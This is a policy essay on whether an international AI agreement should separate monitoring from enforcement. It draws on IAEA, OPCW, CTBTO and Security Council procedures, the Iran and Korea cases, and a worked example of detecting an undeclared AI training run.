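# Separating monitoring from enforcement in an international AI agreement

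## How treaty bodies divide monitoring from enforcement

Treaties that restrict dangerous technologies usually assign monitoring to one institution and enforcement to another. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states without nuclear weapons are not using civilian nuclear material to make bombs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does comparable work under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons. Both agencies report what their inspectors find, but neither can impose economic sanctions or send troops. They can impose some modest penalties, such as suspending a member's privileges, but they depend on the United Nations Security Council or individual governments for stronger measures.

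Monitoring, or verification, means collecting and assessing information about whether a party keeps its obligations. Enforcement means penalizing a party for breaking an obligation, or forcing it to stop. Designers of international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) must decide how far to separate the two, and since 2023 several have used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their starting point.

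### From inspection to penalty

Penalising a breach takes five steps: collecting information, assessing it, finding that a breach occurred, referring the case to an organ with the power to act, and imposing the penalty. In both organisations, a technical secretariat, the permanent staff of inspectors and analysts, collects and assesses the information. A policy organ, in which member states vote, decides whether the facts amount to non-compliance and whether to refer the case.

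| Step | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Collect information | Inspectors of the Department of Safeguards | Inspectors of the Technical Secretariat |
| Assess it | Secretariat and Director General | Technical Secretariat and Director-General |
| Find a breach | Board of Governors | Executive Council, in the main |
| Refer the case | Board of Governors | Executive Council or Conference of the States Parties |
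| Impose a penalty | Board and General Conference for minor measures; Security Council or states for the rest | Conference for minor measures; Security Council or states for the rest |

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), each state without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and declare its nuclear material. Inspectors then compare the declaration with facility records, camera footage, samples and satellite images. *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), written for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) by Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's Department of Safeguards, explains how the agency handles a mismatch. If the records differ from what inspectors saw, staff record a discrepancy. If the discrepancy involves a "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which one cannot rule out that a nuclear explosive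 could be made (8 kg of plutonium, or high enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235), they treat it as a possible anomaly and report it to the Director General. In both cases, the state first gets a chance to explain.

Under Article XII of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board then calls on the state to remedy any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", so the governments on the Board decide whether there was any. Each member has one vote, and most questions need only a simple majority of those present and voting. No member has a veto, so Russia and China could not stop the Board from sending Iran's case to the Security Council in September 2026. They voted against it and lost by 23 votes to 3 (The Express Tribune, 2026).

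UNIDIR concludes that the IAEA Board has discretion in practice over whether to report non-compliance. Under the IAEA Statute, the Board "shall" report it to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly, but the model safeguards agreement uses the weaker "may". The Board's record up to 2020 supports UNIDIR's conclusion. Of the eight cases the Director General had brought to it, the Board sent four to the Security Council for action and two for information only, and decided that the other two did not merit a report to the Council.

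The Board can impose some penalties itself, by cutting or suspending technical assistance and calling for the return of materials and equipment that the agency or its members supplied. If a member persistently violates its agreements, the General Conference, the annual assembly of all members, can suspend that member's privileges by a two-thirds vote on the Board's recommendation. These measures suit an agency that supplies nuclear material, but a government that has built its own enrichment plant has little to return. The IAEA also has neither the authority nor the means to physically stop a diversion, so it still relies mainly on its reports.

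North Korea's case shows how long the full sequence from monitoring to enforcement can take. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that the country's first declaration did not match their own results on plutonium separation. North Korea could not explain the difference and refused a special inspection. On 1 April 1993 the IAEA Board formally found it in non-compliance and referred the matter to the Security Council. North Korea later made a deal with the United States, but the inspectors left at the end of 2002 and the country then announced its withdrawal from the NPT. The Council imposed sanctions through resolution 1718 in October 2006, days after North Korea's first nuclear test. This was more than thirteen years after the Board's finding, and for much of that time the IAEA was not responsible for the next step.

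The OPCW's arrangements are similar but less clear-cut. Its principal organ is the Conference of the States Parties, in which every party sits, and a smaller Executive Council oversees compliance day to day. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes the treaty as rather vague about who determines that a party broke it. Some negotiators thought each state would judge for itself, while others expected the Executive Council to decide. Trapp, who worked in the OPCW's secretariat for thirteen years, infers from the voting rules that the Council has this power. The Council decides substantive matters by two-thirds of its full membership, whereas the Conference must first seek consensus and may vote only if that fails. Legal commentators attribute the difference to the need for prompt decisions about possible violations, which would be easy to block under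 a consensus rule.

The voting rule is reversed for a challenge inspection, which one state can demand at short notice on another's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. The drafters thus made it hard for governments to block fact-finding, but an inspection still depends on a state requesting one, and no state had ever done so when Trapp wrote.

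Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, sets out increasingly severe penalties. If a state ignores the Executive Council's request to fix a compliance problem, the Conference may restrict or suspend its rights under the treaty. If prohibited activities could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the Conference may recommend collective measures to the other parties. In particularly grave cases, it must bring the issue to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. Article XII does not include expulsion, and Article VIII, as reproduced on the website Lewik, says that a party "shall not be deprived of its membership".

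A recommendation leaves the decision with each government. The Conference first used the collective-measures paragraph in November 2023, when it recommended that states, "in accordance with national laws", prevent the transfer to Syria of certain chemical precursors, dual-use manufacturing equipment and related technology (OPCW, 2023).

### The Security Council and its voting rule

The Security Council can go further because Article 25 of the United Nations Charter obliges all UN members to accept and carry out its decisions. Five of its fifteen members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms.

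The UN Security Council's strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the Charter. The Council must first determine, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 41 then allows measures short of force, including completely or partially halting economic relations, interrupting transport and communications, and cutting diplomatic ties. If the Council considers these measures inadequate, it may authorise a blockade or other military action under Article 42. A treaty violation does not automatically meet the Article 39 test, however clear the inspectors' evidence, so when the IAEA or the OPCW refers a case, the Council's fifteen member governments still have to make a separate political decision.

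A substantive UN Security Council resolution needs nine votes in favour from the fifteen members. Any of the five permanent members can veto it by voting against it, but a permanent member's abstention does not block it, according to the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*. Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* explains that the veto does not apply to procedural questions, which need only nine votes. Seven members can also defeat a sanctions resolution without a veto by abstaining, which leaves it at most eight votes.

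A permanent member can veto sanctions against itself. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only in decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes, which fall mainly under Chapter VI, and sanctions come under Chapter VII. A permanent member can also veto sanctions against an ally, as Russia has done for Syria.

### Why the question arises for AI

In 2023 several public figures, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed to the IAEA as a model for governing advanced AI. The phrase "IAEA for AI" became shorthand for a mixed set of ideas. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, found that the proposals generally meant an institution to set and monitor safety standards and to spread the benefits of the technology. Some would also have it monitor advanced chips much as the IAEA monitors uranium. Wasil also noted that the atomic bombings of 1945 had made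 the danger of nuclear weapons obvious before the IAEA was founded, whereas experts still disagreed about whether, when and how AI might cause a catastrophe.

His main reservation was about enforcement. The IAEA and the OPCW verify compliance but rely largely on the Security Council and their member states to enforce it, so the outcome depends on what the major powers want. That dependence could be greater for AI than for nuclear weapons. The NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to accept comprehensive safeguards. The five nuclear powers it recognises, which are also the five permanent members of the Security Council, accept inspections under voluntary agreements. The IAEA's enforcement cases have therefore concerned countries without a veto, such as Iraq and North Korea. An agreement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, would have the most to check in the United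 States and China, which both hold vetoes.

An early academic map of the possible institutions already shows how little place there was for penalties. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a group of eleven authors from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, sorted the tasks that an international body might perform into two families. They called one of these "International Rulemaking and Enforcement" and listed four functions in it:

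- setting safety norms and standards for how developers build and release AI
- supporting the implementation of those standards
- monitoring compliance, through audits and evaluations and by issuing certificates or licences
- controlling inputs, which means managing or monitoring models, compute, data and other ingredients

None of the four functions consists of penalizing a state that breaks the rules. Licensing comes closest, because a body that grants licences can also withhold them, but the effect depends on how governments treat unlicensed systems. Ho and colleagues suggest that states might restrict imports of AI from countries without certification, much as states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that lack certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization. Control of inputs can also hurt a country that loses access to chips, but their example is the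 export controls that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands placed on sales to China. In both cases, national governments impose the consequences. Ho and colleagues describe their list as non-exhaustive, so the absence of a penalty function is not an argument against having one, but anyone who builds on this scheme has to look elsewhere for a way to penalize violations.

### What an AI monitor would check

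The least intrusive monitor would only receive reports. Ho and colleagues compare this with the Paris Agreement on climate change, under which countries report on themselves, and mention proposals for developers to register their large training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. A more intrusive body would examine whether each country had adopted adequate rules and applied them. The most intrusive would send inspectors to look for and visit large data centres, an approach partly modelled on IAEA safeguards. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder to reach as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

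An AI monitor might compare the data centres a state has declared with what inspectors see on site. It might keep an inventory of advanced chips to notice when a large number goes missing. It could also check whether the big training runs in those data centres match the ones developers registered, and whether finished models passed the safety tests the agreement requires. Much of this would mean inspecting private companies. The OPCW's verification already covers chemical industry plants, which is a precedent for holding a state to account for what happens on a firm's premises.

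Most of these checks concern compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. People can find and count large data centres, whereas software and data are easy to copy and leave no outward trace. Ho and colleagues argue that significant projects are easier to track because advanced AI depends on large amounts of computing, and that overseeing data centres might reveal training runs that break an agreement. They add that a small number of countries host most of the cloud industry and the chip supply chain. A monitor would therefore have relatively few places to start.

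A fixed limit is harder to set for compute than for plutonium. The IAEA can define a significant quantity in kilograms because the physics of a bomb does not change from year to year. On estimates that Ho and colleagues cited in 2023, the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a system that cost 100 million dollars to train would cost about one million four years later, and a limit on chips or computing operations would let through more capable systems each year unless somebody kept lowering it. Counting chips also cannot show whether a model is safe. To judge that, the monitor needs access to the model or to trustworthy test results, which could expose commercial and state secrets. Ho and colleagues raise the possibility that automated monitoring could allow closer inspection of training runs without revealing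 those secrets.

The IAEA has good tools for checking what a state has declared, but UNIDIR notes that finding clandestine nuclear facilities usually takes intelligence capabilities that the agency does not have, so it relies heavily on information from governments. An AI monitor would probably need the same help to find a hidden data centre.

Suppose the monitor gets this help, and its inspectors confirm an undeclared training run in a country that has signed the agreement. The agreement's designers must have decided beforehand whether the monitor's job ends with publishing its findings or whether it may also penalize the country. To decide, they need to know what a monitor protects by staying out of enforcement, and what it leaves exposed if the governments that are supposed to act on its report choose not to.

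## Who declares a breach

A monitor's role can end at any of several steps between a sensor reading and a call for penalties. The monitor can hand over raw data, or it can assess the data and state what happened, for instance that something exploded under a certain mountain or that a store holds less plutonium than its records show. It can also attribute the act to a state, a company or a person, find that the act broke an obligation, and recommend how governments should respond. Raw data and factual assessments depend mostly on instruments and the skill of the people who read them. A finding of non-compliance also depends on how someone interprets the treaty, and a recommendation depends on what that person expects a penalty to achieve.

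### A monitor that leaves the judgement to states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) stops further short of declaring a breach than the other nuclear monitors do. The 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but it has not entered into force because 44 named states must ratify it first. Eight of them never have, and Russia withdrew its ratification. A preparatory commission in Vienna already runs the monitoring network, which will have 337 stations and laboratories when complete. The network detects seismic waves, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases.

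The stations send their readings to the International Data Centre, also in Vienna. Software and then human analysts combine the signals from several stations into a list of events, each with an estimated time, place, depth and magnitude. The centre can screen out events that look natural. A tremor a hundred kilometres down cannot be a test, because nobody can dig a shaft that deep, and shallow earthquakes usually send stronger waves along the surface than explosions of similar size. Analysts do not label the remaining events as nuclear tests. The treaty's Protocol leaves the final judgement on the nature of any event to the member states, which receive the raw data and the analysts' bulletins.

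When North Korea tested a nuclear device in January 2016, the CTBTO announced that its stations had picked up an unusual seismic event, and governments called it a nuclear test. The CTBTO's restraint mattered little, because North Korea had announced the test itself. It could matter more in a doubtful case, where governments with their own seismologists and satellites could judge the data themselves, while the others would have to choose whose judgment to trust. On-site inspections could settle some of these doubts, but only after the treaty enters into force, and 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council would have to approve each one.

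### From inspector to Board under Article XII.C

IAEA staff assess what a state has done with its nuclear material and tell the Board of Governors where it has failed to meet its obligations. Article XII.C of the agency's 1957 Statute uses "shall" for every step from the inspectors' report to the Security Council, so on paper the only real decision is whether a breach occurred. Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, reviewed the agency's eight significant cases up to that time and concluded that none had followed the direct path set out in the Statute.

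One reason is that the Statute does not define non-compliance, and the member states have not tried to agree on a definition. The standard safeguards agreement deals with the subject in two paragraphs, without using the word. So the agency's staff have to decide which failures are serious enough to report to the Board, and the Board has to decide whether to call them non-compliance.

The staff's choice removes most violations from view. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, describes it in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*. Far more violations occur than the Board ever receives special reports on, and the lesser ones appear, if at all, in an annual report on safeguards. Judging from past practice, Jenkins thinks that the safeguards department writes a special report if at least one of these conditions holds:

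- the violation makes it impracticable to carry out the safeguards agreement, for example because the state refuses to cooperate
- it suggests that the state has diverted nuclear material, or may have done so
- there is some sign of possible intent to build weapons

The Director General also has discretion in reporting a breach, as the Iran case showed in 2003. The United States wanted the secretariat to describe Iran's failures as "non-compliance", because it expected that word to send the case to the Security Council under the Statute. France, Germany and the United Kingdom were negotiating with Iran and did not want a finding yet. According to Findlay, Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, asked the agency's lawyers, who advised him that he could decide whether and when to report non-compliance, and that "breach" and "failure to comply" meant the same thing. So his report of 10 November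 2003 referred to Iran's breaches of its obligation to comply, and the Board copied the phrase into its resolution. When Findlay published his article, the secretariat had not used the word "non-compliance" about Iran, or in the later cases of Libya, South Korea, Egypt and Syria.

Although the lawyers saw no difference in meaning, the substitution let the staff describe everything they had seen while the governments on the Board kept control of the word that had legal consequences. Findlay agrees that the Board and the Security Council should declare a state in non-compliance. But he wants the secretariat to give them analysis as well as data, and to say clearly where the evidence shows a breach, so his advice would not suit the CTBTO's model.

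Some of the 35 governments on the Board may hesitate to declare a breach because they find the evidence unconvincing. Others may want to give the accused state time to explain itself, which the safeguards agreement obliges the Board to do anyway, or to keep the case away from a Security Council whose reaction they cannot predict. The Board tries for consensus first and votes only if that fails. Findlay found that votes in favour of declaring non-compliance had steadily declined. He attributes this largely to a split between Western governments and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, but also to more complex cases, ambiguous data and solidarity among the accused states.

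Evidence or even grounds for suspicion of a weapons programme had been enough in the five cases that the Board had reported to the Council when Jenkins wrote; Board members do not ask for proof. The standard safeguards agreement also lets the Board act if the agency is "not able to verify" that a state has diverted nothing. Jenkins points out that this can mean either that the state withheld the cooperation inspectors needed or that inspectors did their work and still lacked grounds to rule out a diversion. The two situations call for different evidence, and the member states have never settled which one the wording covers.

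### Similar failures, different findings

In 2004 inspectors reported that South Korean scientists had carried out undeclared experiments over many years and had produced small quantities of fissile material, about 0.7 grams of plutonium and 0.2 grams of enriched uranium according to the Director General's report that November. Inspectors also reported that some South Korean authorities had at first taken steps that looked like concealment. The Board still did not find South Korea in non-compliance. According to Jenkins, the members accepted the government's assurance that it had known nothing of the experiments. They also gave weight to signs that the work had stopped and to the lack of evidence that the government wanted to be able to make nuclear weapons.

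Egypt's case came to the Board in 2005. Inspectors again reported long-running, undeclared experiments with undeclared material that had yielded small quantities of fissile material, and the Board again made no finding.

The Board treated Romania differently from South Korea. In 1992 it found that Romania had broken its safeguards agreement by separating about 0.1 grams of plutonium in 1985, under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, and reported the case to the Security Council "for information purposes only". The South Korean experiments had produced about seven times as much plutonium. The Board may have treated the cases differently because Romania's new government had asked the agency to look into its predecessor's work, so a finding did the new government little harm.

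Jenkins argues that the Board's decisions depended on whether a case had implications for international peace and security. In the cases that went to the Council, he writes, inspectors had reported activities related to the production of fissile material, material kept outside safeguards or diverted from them, a policy of concealment, signs that the state had acted deliberately, and grounds to suspect that it wanted the capacity to build nuclear weapons. South Korea's case had some of these features too. He concedes that a finding there would have been useful, because it would have set a low bar for later cases, but he believes that events have since borne out the Board's judgement that South Korea posed no threat.

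That may well be right, but the Board does not explain why it does or doesn't make a finding. Jenkins acknowledges that this weakens his proposal that members treat past cases as something like case law. Outsiders have to reconstruct the reasons from the preambles of resolutions and records of the discussion. They cannot easily tell whether South Korea avoided a finding because its experiments were harmless or because it had influential allies on the Board.

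In 2009 the International Commission on Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament, an independent panel, proposed that the IAEA keep essentially to technical criteria and leave the political consequences to the Security Council. It argued that worry about those consequences had delayed the finding on Iran by almost three years and put the agency's credibility at risk. Jenkins replies that the delay was under two years and that the Board chose it deliberately. In October 2003 Iran had offered to suspend enrichment and accept stricter inspections, and nearly every Board member was content to give diplomacy a chance. He adds that the same governments instruct their representatives on the Board and on the Council, so they would still make the political judgement if it moved to the Council.

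Jenkins also considers letting the Director General make the finding, since an official might be more neutral than a committee of governments. He rejects the idea because Director General ElBaradei openly opposed a finding against Iran in 2005. Jenkins thinks that if ElBaradei had made the decision, there would most likely have been no finding, despite what the inspectors had reported since May 2003. Jenkins was his country's ambassador during these disputes and is defending a body on which he served. Still, the episode gives reason to doubt that an international official would be neutral about the consequences of a finding.

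### Iran's two findings and two referrals

The Board has applied the procedure to Iran twice. Each time, it found non-compliance in one resolution and reported the case to the Security Council in a later one.

| Date | Decision of the Board | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Finding of non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Report to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
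| 12 June 2025 | New finding of non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 9 September 2026 | Report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The first round began with allegations in 2002 that Iran was building undeclared nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. In September 2005 the Board found that Iran's "many failures and breaches" amounted to non-compliance. It also found that the case raised questions within the Security Council's competence, but left a later meeting to decide when to report Iran to the Council. According to Jenkins, the report had followed within days of the finding in every other case, and the Board delayed this one for political reasons, to put pressure on Iran. Russia and China abstained in September but voted in February 2006 to report Iran, which allowed the Council to act. In July the Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, and in December it imposed its first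 sanctions.

The June 2025 finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had investigated for years and Iran had failed to explain. The vote came a day before Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The United States joined the attack, the agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and Iran suspended cooperation. Iran has since accused the agency of serving Iran's enemies.

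Almost fifteen months passed between this finding and the referral, compared with a little over four months in 2005 and 2006. The Board adopted two other resolutions in between. The British ambassador introduced the first in November 2025 on behalf of France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States (Kitsell 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*). It required the Director General to report on Iran's uranium stocks and centrifuges before every regular Board meeting. The Russian Federation (2025) objected that nothing in his latest report amounted to a request for a resolution. The Board does not legally need a request from the Director General before it acts, but the objection shows how a government can use the secretariat's silence as an argument against a finding. In June 2026 the Board demanded access for inspectors and an account of Iran's highly enriched uranium but still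 did not refer the case to the Security Council, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026).

Sources disagree about when the Board made its new finding in the second round. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates it to June 2026 and gives the refusal of access after the bombing as the reason. Murphy and the four Western governments that proposed the referral date it to June 2025, before the war. The earlier date is correct, and it matters for the argument about Iran's conduct because the Board made its finding before anyone bombed the sites that inspectors now cannot enter.

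In its resolution of 9 September 2026, the Board noted Iran's continued non-compliance, asked the Director General to report the case, and called on Iran to enter talks without preconditions (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*). Russia, China and Niger voted against. In a joint statement with Iran, Russia and China complained that the decision had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. The procedure does not support the second complaint, because the Statute gives the finding to a body of governments, and Russia and China had themselves voted in that body to report Iran in 2006.

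The Security Council took up the case on 27 October. Russia and China voted against putting it on the agenda and lost by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining (News, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*). On 17 September they had vetoed a US draft resolution on monitoring the UN sanctions against Iran (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*), but they could not veto the agenda vote because it was procedural. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, told the Council that Iran had still not given inspectors what they needed to verify its declared nuclear material, including about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium.

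When the Board met again in November, Grossi suggested "gradual, technical steps" that could bring inspectors back, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). The four Western governments cited his latest report, in which the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. They added that inspectors had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for about 18 months, as quoted in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. A day before the Western statement, Iran, Russia and China had jointly declared that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats ended.

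The agency stops short of accusing Iran in that report. Its staff measured the stockpile before the war, and by their standard the uranium would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. They do not know where all of it is now. The Iranian news site Tabnak, which published *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) as the full text of the report, stresses that a failure to verify does not prove that Iran has moved material into a weapons programme. In the same text, the agency recalls warning Iran on 29 January 2026 that it would be unable to rule out a diversion if Iran kept withholding information and access. Iran therefore knew months in advance what the inspectors would report if it continued to refuse.

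### An undeclared training run

A monitor of an AI agreement would face the same choice of where to stop, and its methods of measurement would be less settled. Suppose an agreement requires states to register every training run that uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Sales records show that a company in one member state bought 10,000 advanced chips that are missing from the state's declaration. Satellite images show a new building with a large cooling plant, and electricity records suggest that it has run for 90 days.

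Inspectors can estimate the number of operations by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the time they ran and the share of that speed they actually reached. If each chip can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, 10,000 of them running at top speed for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) would do 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Chips do not reach their top speed in practice. At 40 per cent of it, the total would be about 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, three times the limit. At 10 per cent, it would be 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below the limit. The sales records therefore show that the company could have exceeded the limit, but inspectors would need power readings or computer logs to find out whether it did.

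Even an exact total would not show what the chips were doing. The company might have used them to train one large model, train several smaller ones, or answer questions from the users of a finished model. Inspectors could tell these uses apart from logs and copies of a model saved during training, if the company kept these records and inspectors could check that nobody had altered them.

| Statement | What would support it | How far measurement goes |
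|---|---|---|
| The state did not declare 10,000 chips | Sales records, serial numbers, a count on site | Nearly all the way |
| The chips did about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Power readings, logs, tests of the chips | To an estimate with a margin of error |
| They trained a single model | Logs, saved copies of the model, network traffic | To a likely explanation |
| The company did it and the government knew | Contracts, access records, interviews, intelligence | Part of the way |
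| The state broke the agreement | The facts above and the text of the agreement | To the facts only |
| The model is dangerous | Test results and a decision about acceptable risk | To the test results only |
| Other states should cut off chip sales | A view of what the penalty would achieve | Hardly at all |

Attributing a breach to a state would be harder than it usually is for a nuclear plant. A serial number may identify who bought a chip, but the owner of a data centre can rent out its chips to a developer on another continent. The government may also say it knew nothing of the training run, as South Korea's government did about its scientists' nuclear experiments. The agreement would have to specify whether a state is responsible for every company on its territory or only for what its officials knew or should have known. If it leaves that open, the policy organ will decide case by case,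 and friends of the accused state will have an incentive to accept its claim of ignorance.

Deciding whether a model is dangerous takes a different kind of judgement. Inspectors could report how many tasks it completed in a test of hacking skills, and other laboratories could repeat the test. But someone must first choose the tests and decide which score is too high. The judgement also depends on who has access to the model, what safeguards it has, and how well the testers brought out its abilities. Two competent teams could agree on all the scores and still disagree about the danger. If the agreement banned only "dangerous" models, inspectors could hardly report a breach without taking sides in that dispute.

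A precise compute threshold would avoid much of this. If the agreement required registration of any run above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, an unregistered run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> would be a breach even if the model turned out to be harmless. Inspectors could report the number of operations, the margin of error and that the run was unregistered, which would leave little for a policy organ to interpret. Selective findings would also be harder to defend, because anyone could compare an ally's number with a rival's.

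Even with the threshold, negotiators would have to decide whether further training of an existing model adds to that model's total, and whether to combine runs that a developer splits between two sites. If the limit fell within a measurement's margin of error, inspectors could not say whether the run had exceeded it. Inspectors would also have to distinguish a company that hid a run from one whose engineers let a permitted run go on too long. Findlay considers the same distinction, between inadvertent and wilful failures, crucial in Iran's case.

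A numerical limit would not by itself stop governments from deciding which breaches to pursue. The IAEA already had a figure for plutonium, the "significant quantity" of 8 kg. South Korea's experiments involved less than a ten-thousandth of that, and the Board still had to decide whether a small undeclared amount mattered. Jenkins also warns that if non-compliance is defined exactly, a majority of members can refuse to report something threatening because it falls outside the definition. A training run of 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations that produced a model skilled at attacking power grids would be such a case. An agreement could address this by letting inspectors declare breaches of the numerical limit themselves and leaving other threats to a vote of the policy organ.

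The company or its government might also turn the inspectors away. The inspectors could then use the IAEA's wording and report that they were not able to conclude that the run stayed below the limit. This would be accurate and would accuse nobody of more than withholding access. For such a report to matter, the agreement would need to require developers to keep logs and admit inspectors, and to specify that refusal is a breach. Otherwise the member states would have to argue, after the refusal, about what the inspectors' wording means.

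## How the division protects the monitor's credibility

An inspector's report is useful only if governments that never saw the evidence believe it. Supporters of the division argue that inspectors are easier to believe when they have no say over penalties. Such inspectors have less reason to slant their findings, other states have less reason to seek control of the body they work for, and the inspected state has less reason to keep them out. Rival governments can also accept the inspectors' facts while disagreeing about the response.

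### Why inspectors without penalties are easier to believe

Officials who both write the report and choose the penalty know what their findings will lead to. They may describe a serious breach as a technical lapse because they fear that sanctions will start a war, or treat weak evidence as strong because they think the monitored government is dangerous.

Suppose one in five inspected states is breaking an agreement, and three monitors differ only in how readily they accuse states of violations.

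| Monitor | Accuses a state that cheats | Accuses a state that complies | Chance of cheating after an accusation | Chance of cheating after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports what it finds | 90% | 5% | 82% | 3% |
| Wants penalties | 95% | 30% | 44% | 2% |
| Fears penalties | 40% | 1% | 91% | 13% |

The last two columns follow from Bayes' rule. If the honest monitor inspects 100 states, it correctly accuses 18 of the 20 cheats and wrongly accuses 4 of the 80 others, so 18 of its 22 accusations are correct. Most accusations from the monitor that wants penalties are wrong. The monitor that fears penalties accuses so rarely that its accusations are very convincing, but its clean reports are much weaker evidence of compliance.

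Political scientists have found similar effects in other settings. Randall Calvert showed in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) that a decision-maker can sensibly prefer a biased adviser, because advice that goes against the bias is very informative. In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), Andrew Kydd argued that a mediator who warns one side of its opponent's resolve may need to favour that side to be believed. A neutral mediator who only wants peace would give the same warning whether or not it was true.

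By this logic, a monitor could lean to one side and still be useful, but an arms agreement's reports have readers on several sides. Few people in Beijing would believe a monitor with American sympathies if it accused China, though people everywhere would believe it if it accused the United States. Alexander Thompson's *Coercion Through IOs* (2006) makes the related point that the Security Council's approval of force reassures other countries because its members' interests differ so much that they are unlikely to approve a purely selfish war.

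The argument about capture is that governments will put less effort into controlling a body that only writes reports than one that can cut off trade. This is plausible if the power to impose penalties is the main reason to want control of the body. But inspectors can also enter places that foreign governments cannot, and that access can be very valuable to an intelligence service.

Even a state that complies may worry that the information it hands over will lead to harsh treatment for a bookkeeping error. It has more reason to give inspectors access if they can't punish it themselves. The effect depends on how far the state believes that another body will decide separately whether to punish it.

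The division also lets rivals agree on the facts when they disagree about the response. Russia can accept the IAEA's pre-war figure for Iran's highly enriched uranium and still vote against sanctions. If one vote decided both the figure and the sanctions, a government that opposed the sanctions would have to dispute the figure.

### Secret evidence

Monitors often learn of hidden sites from intelligence services. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that states often want to expose another state's violations but hold back to protect their sources and methods. An international body that can keep secrets eases this problem because it can analyse and act on intelligence without publishing it. Carnegie and Carson tested this on newly compiled data about intelligence disclosures and on all known cases of nuclear proliferation. According to a summary by PoliSciData, states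 shared more with the IAEA once it could protect intelligence better, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The agency's inspection powers also grew after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, so it is hard to say how much of the fall came from better secrecy.

The same summary mentions a drawback: states that share intelligence gain leverage. They choose which violations the monitor hears about. Even if inspectors check every tip honestly and make only true accusations, they will mostly catch the enemies of the countries with the best spies. Outsiders also cannot check evidence they are not allowed to see. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing is risky for both monitors and intelligence agencies, but considers it critical to effective verification.

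Enforcers have their own reasons to keep some violations secret. Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* argues that publicising violations can weaken a treaty, because governments learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by it. Enforcers who understand this are selective about which violations they publicise. That is a further reason to give the reporting to someone else, because if the enforcer decides what to publish, other countries can learn very little from its silence about a particular country.

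### UNSCOM and UNMOVIC in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM reported to the Council, which alone could lift the sanctions on Iraq, so monitoring was formally separate from enforcement. But the Council had promised to end the embargo on Iraqi oil once Iraq had disarmed, and every report of a missing weapon helped keep the embargo in place. According to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a history by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, Iraq complained that inspectors would always want more and that inspections were a means of prolonging the sanctions.

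UNSCOM's technical record was good. It accounted for all but two of 819 imported missiles and supervised or certified the elimination of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, as a review panel recorded in Amorim (1999), *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*. It also uncovered a biological weapons programme that Iraq had hidden until 1995. But it depended heavily on a few governments, which seconded and paid nearly all its staff and lent it aircraft, equipment and satellite images. In its first years it had no approved budget, and its chairman spent much of his time asking for money.

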